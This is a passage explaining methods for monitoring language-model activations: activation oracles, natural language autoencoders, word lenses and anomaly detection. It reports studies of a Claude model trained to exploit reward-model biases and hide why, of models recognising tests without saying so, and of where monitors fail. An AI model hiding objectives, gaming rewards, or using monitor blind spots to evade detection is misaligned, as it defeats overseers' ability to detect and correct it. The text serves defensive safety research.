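A sentence can combine familiar words to describe something missing from a dictionary's fixed set of entries, so several groups have trained language models to describe activations in sentences.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, they fine-tuned a model to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the purpose of the hinting game. Adding more varied training tasks consistently improved the oracles, and even narrowly trained ones could often answer unfamiliar questions.

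It is hard to tell how much an oracle learns from activations beyond what it could learn from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion. An oracle can reconstruct the words around an activation and answer from those, which would make it an indirect text monitor. The paper reports partial improvements from giving oracles activations from several layers and tokens and from using better training conversations, but predicts that a better basic training task would bring the largest gains.

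A question can also mislead an oracle by suggesting an answer, as when a developer asks whether a request involves fraud. Developers also won't know to ask about lanterning if they have never heard of it.

#### Descriptions without a question

Natural language autoencoders avoid the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a study from Anthropic, start with two copies of the model under study. The first copy, V, turns an activation h into a short written description. The second, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing

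loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

If the description leaves out something important, R can't restore it. The trained pairs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. The loss doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish that R could still decode. Training both copies on ordinary summaries beforehand prevented this.

Descriptions of a model's activations have helped researchers find causes of its behavior that nobody had thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the most obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

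Descriptions can also reveal concepts that a model's output never mentions, which a text monitor cannot access directly. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of Opus 4.6's transcripts had a description that identified the situation as a test. In seven of those ten evaluations, the model's output never stated this.

#### A test with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a more demanding test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught this version to exploit most of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so. An AI agent then had to investigate the model and find the common cause of its odd habits.

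Agents using natural language autoencoders trained only on general text could find the cause without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text led agents to individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not to the idea that connected them. This failure would be expected for a rare concept, given the argument about dictionary size.

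The success was limited. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026), a commentary on the study, puts the success rate at 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the baselines. The tool also had an advantage, because both copies started from the weights of the model under investigation, which had already learned the invented documents. Results also depended on the layer used, as a version trained on activations from a later layer described individual biases but not their common cause.

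#### False details and steering by description

Descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that reappeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. A monitor should therefore treat a description as a lead to check, especially since the researchers could measure errors only in claims about the text, not in claims about the model's thinking.

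The method also offers a way to steer without collecting examples. A developer edits a description, has R convert both versions into activations, and uses the difference as the steering vector:

v = R(edited description) − R(original description)

While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme about a rabbit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to suit a mouse. Steering with the resulting vector changed the rhyme about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd. In principle, a developer could describe lanterning in the same way, but nobody has tested whether R produces a useful vector for a harm the model has never encountered.

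Simpler tools produce single words instead of sentences. Anthropic's J++ lens (October 2026) uses one linear map at each layer to read out words for the concepts a model is using in its reasoning. It finds intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than its predecessor. But a list of words such as "gift", "contract" and "income" could still leave a reviewer unsure how the concepts are related.

Tools that read activations may matter more as models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to read. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

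### Flagging unfamiliar activations

Anomaly detection doesn't try to find out what an activation means. The developer records activations from cases they trust, then measures how far each new activation lies from them. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much activations normally vary in each direction. If two entries vary independently, with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

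distance = √(((h₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((h₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)²)

Suppose an activation's two entries both average 0 and have standard deviations of 1 and 10. The activation (5, 0) then has a distance of 5, while (0, 20) has a distance of 2, because the second entry normally varies more.

*Mechanistic* anomaly detection, a problem Paul Christiano introduced, has the narrower aim of detecting when a model produces its answer by an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks normal. The research group EleutherAI tested this by training a model to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and by an unreliable rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. EleutherAI gave the detectors only easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether they could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names.

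The Mahalanobis distance gave an average AUROC of 0.87, and a method that also used the whole batch of unlabelled test cases reached 0.94. Both methods scored about 0.99 or higher on most datasets, but no method worked consistently on a set of science questions or a set about sentiment. Detectors based on activations also did poorly on a test of logical inference.

The correct answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy science questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones. A detector that learned what was normal from the easy questions would therefore flag the hard ones as abnormal for a reason unrelated to Alice or Bob. In another dataset, about city populations, hard questions also produced visibly different activations from easy ones, but the detector still worked there.

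Real traffic constantly changes in harmless ways, as people ask about new products, write in rare languages and take up obscure hobbies. Suppose a detector flags the most unusual 1% of a million requests, and one in a thousand of those flagged is harmful. Reviewers then read 10,000 requests to find ten harmful ones. Narrowing the definition of "unusual" reduces the work but may exclude harmful requests.

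A harmful request can also look ordinary. Lanterning combines common ingredients, so its activations may lie well within the normal range. If early cases are already in the trusted data, the detector will learn to treat them as normal. The experiment with Alice and Bob was also easier than detecting new harms because every anomaly came from the same rule, while new harms could each look different.

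### Matching the remedy to the gap

Which remedy makes sense depends on what is missing:

| What is missing | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A strong enough encoding | More examples in the model's own training data | Requires retraining, and the evidence is for toxicity in a small model |
| A single direction | Nonlinear probes, or several linear ones | Can still learn shortcuts from narrow data |
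| Examples for the safeguard | Varied real data, or examples made by steering | Someone has to identify the harm first |
| A name for something the model represents | Sparse autoencoders, or descriptions of activations | Rare concepts may have no feature, and descriptions contain false details |
| Any concept of the harm in the model | Text monitors with a written policy, or anomaly detection | The policy needs an author, and most anomalies are harmless |

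Several of these remedies also become available at different times. Before anyone has reported lanterning, a developer can only look for unusual activity or read descriptions of what the model is doing, and either may miss it. Once the first victims explain what happened, the developer can write a policy and have a text monitor checking for the fraud within hours. The monitor would have to read all the relevant traffic, because the developer can't trust the existing probe to pass on the right cases. With a few hundred confirmed examples, the developer can train a new probe and go back to using the text monitor only for uncertain cases.
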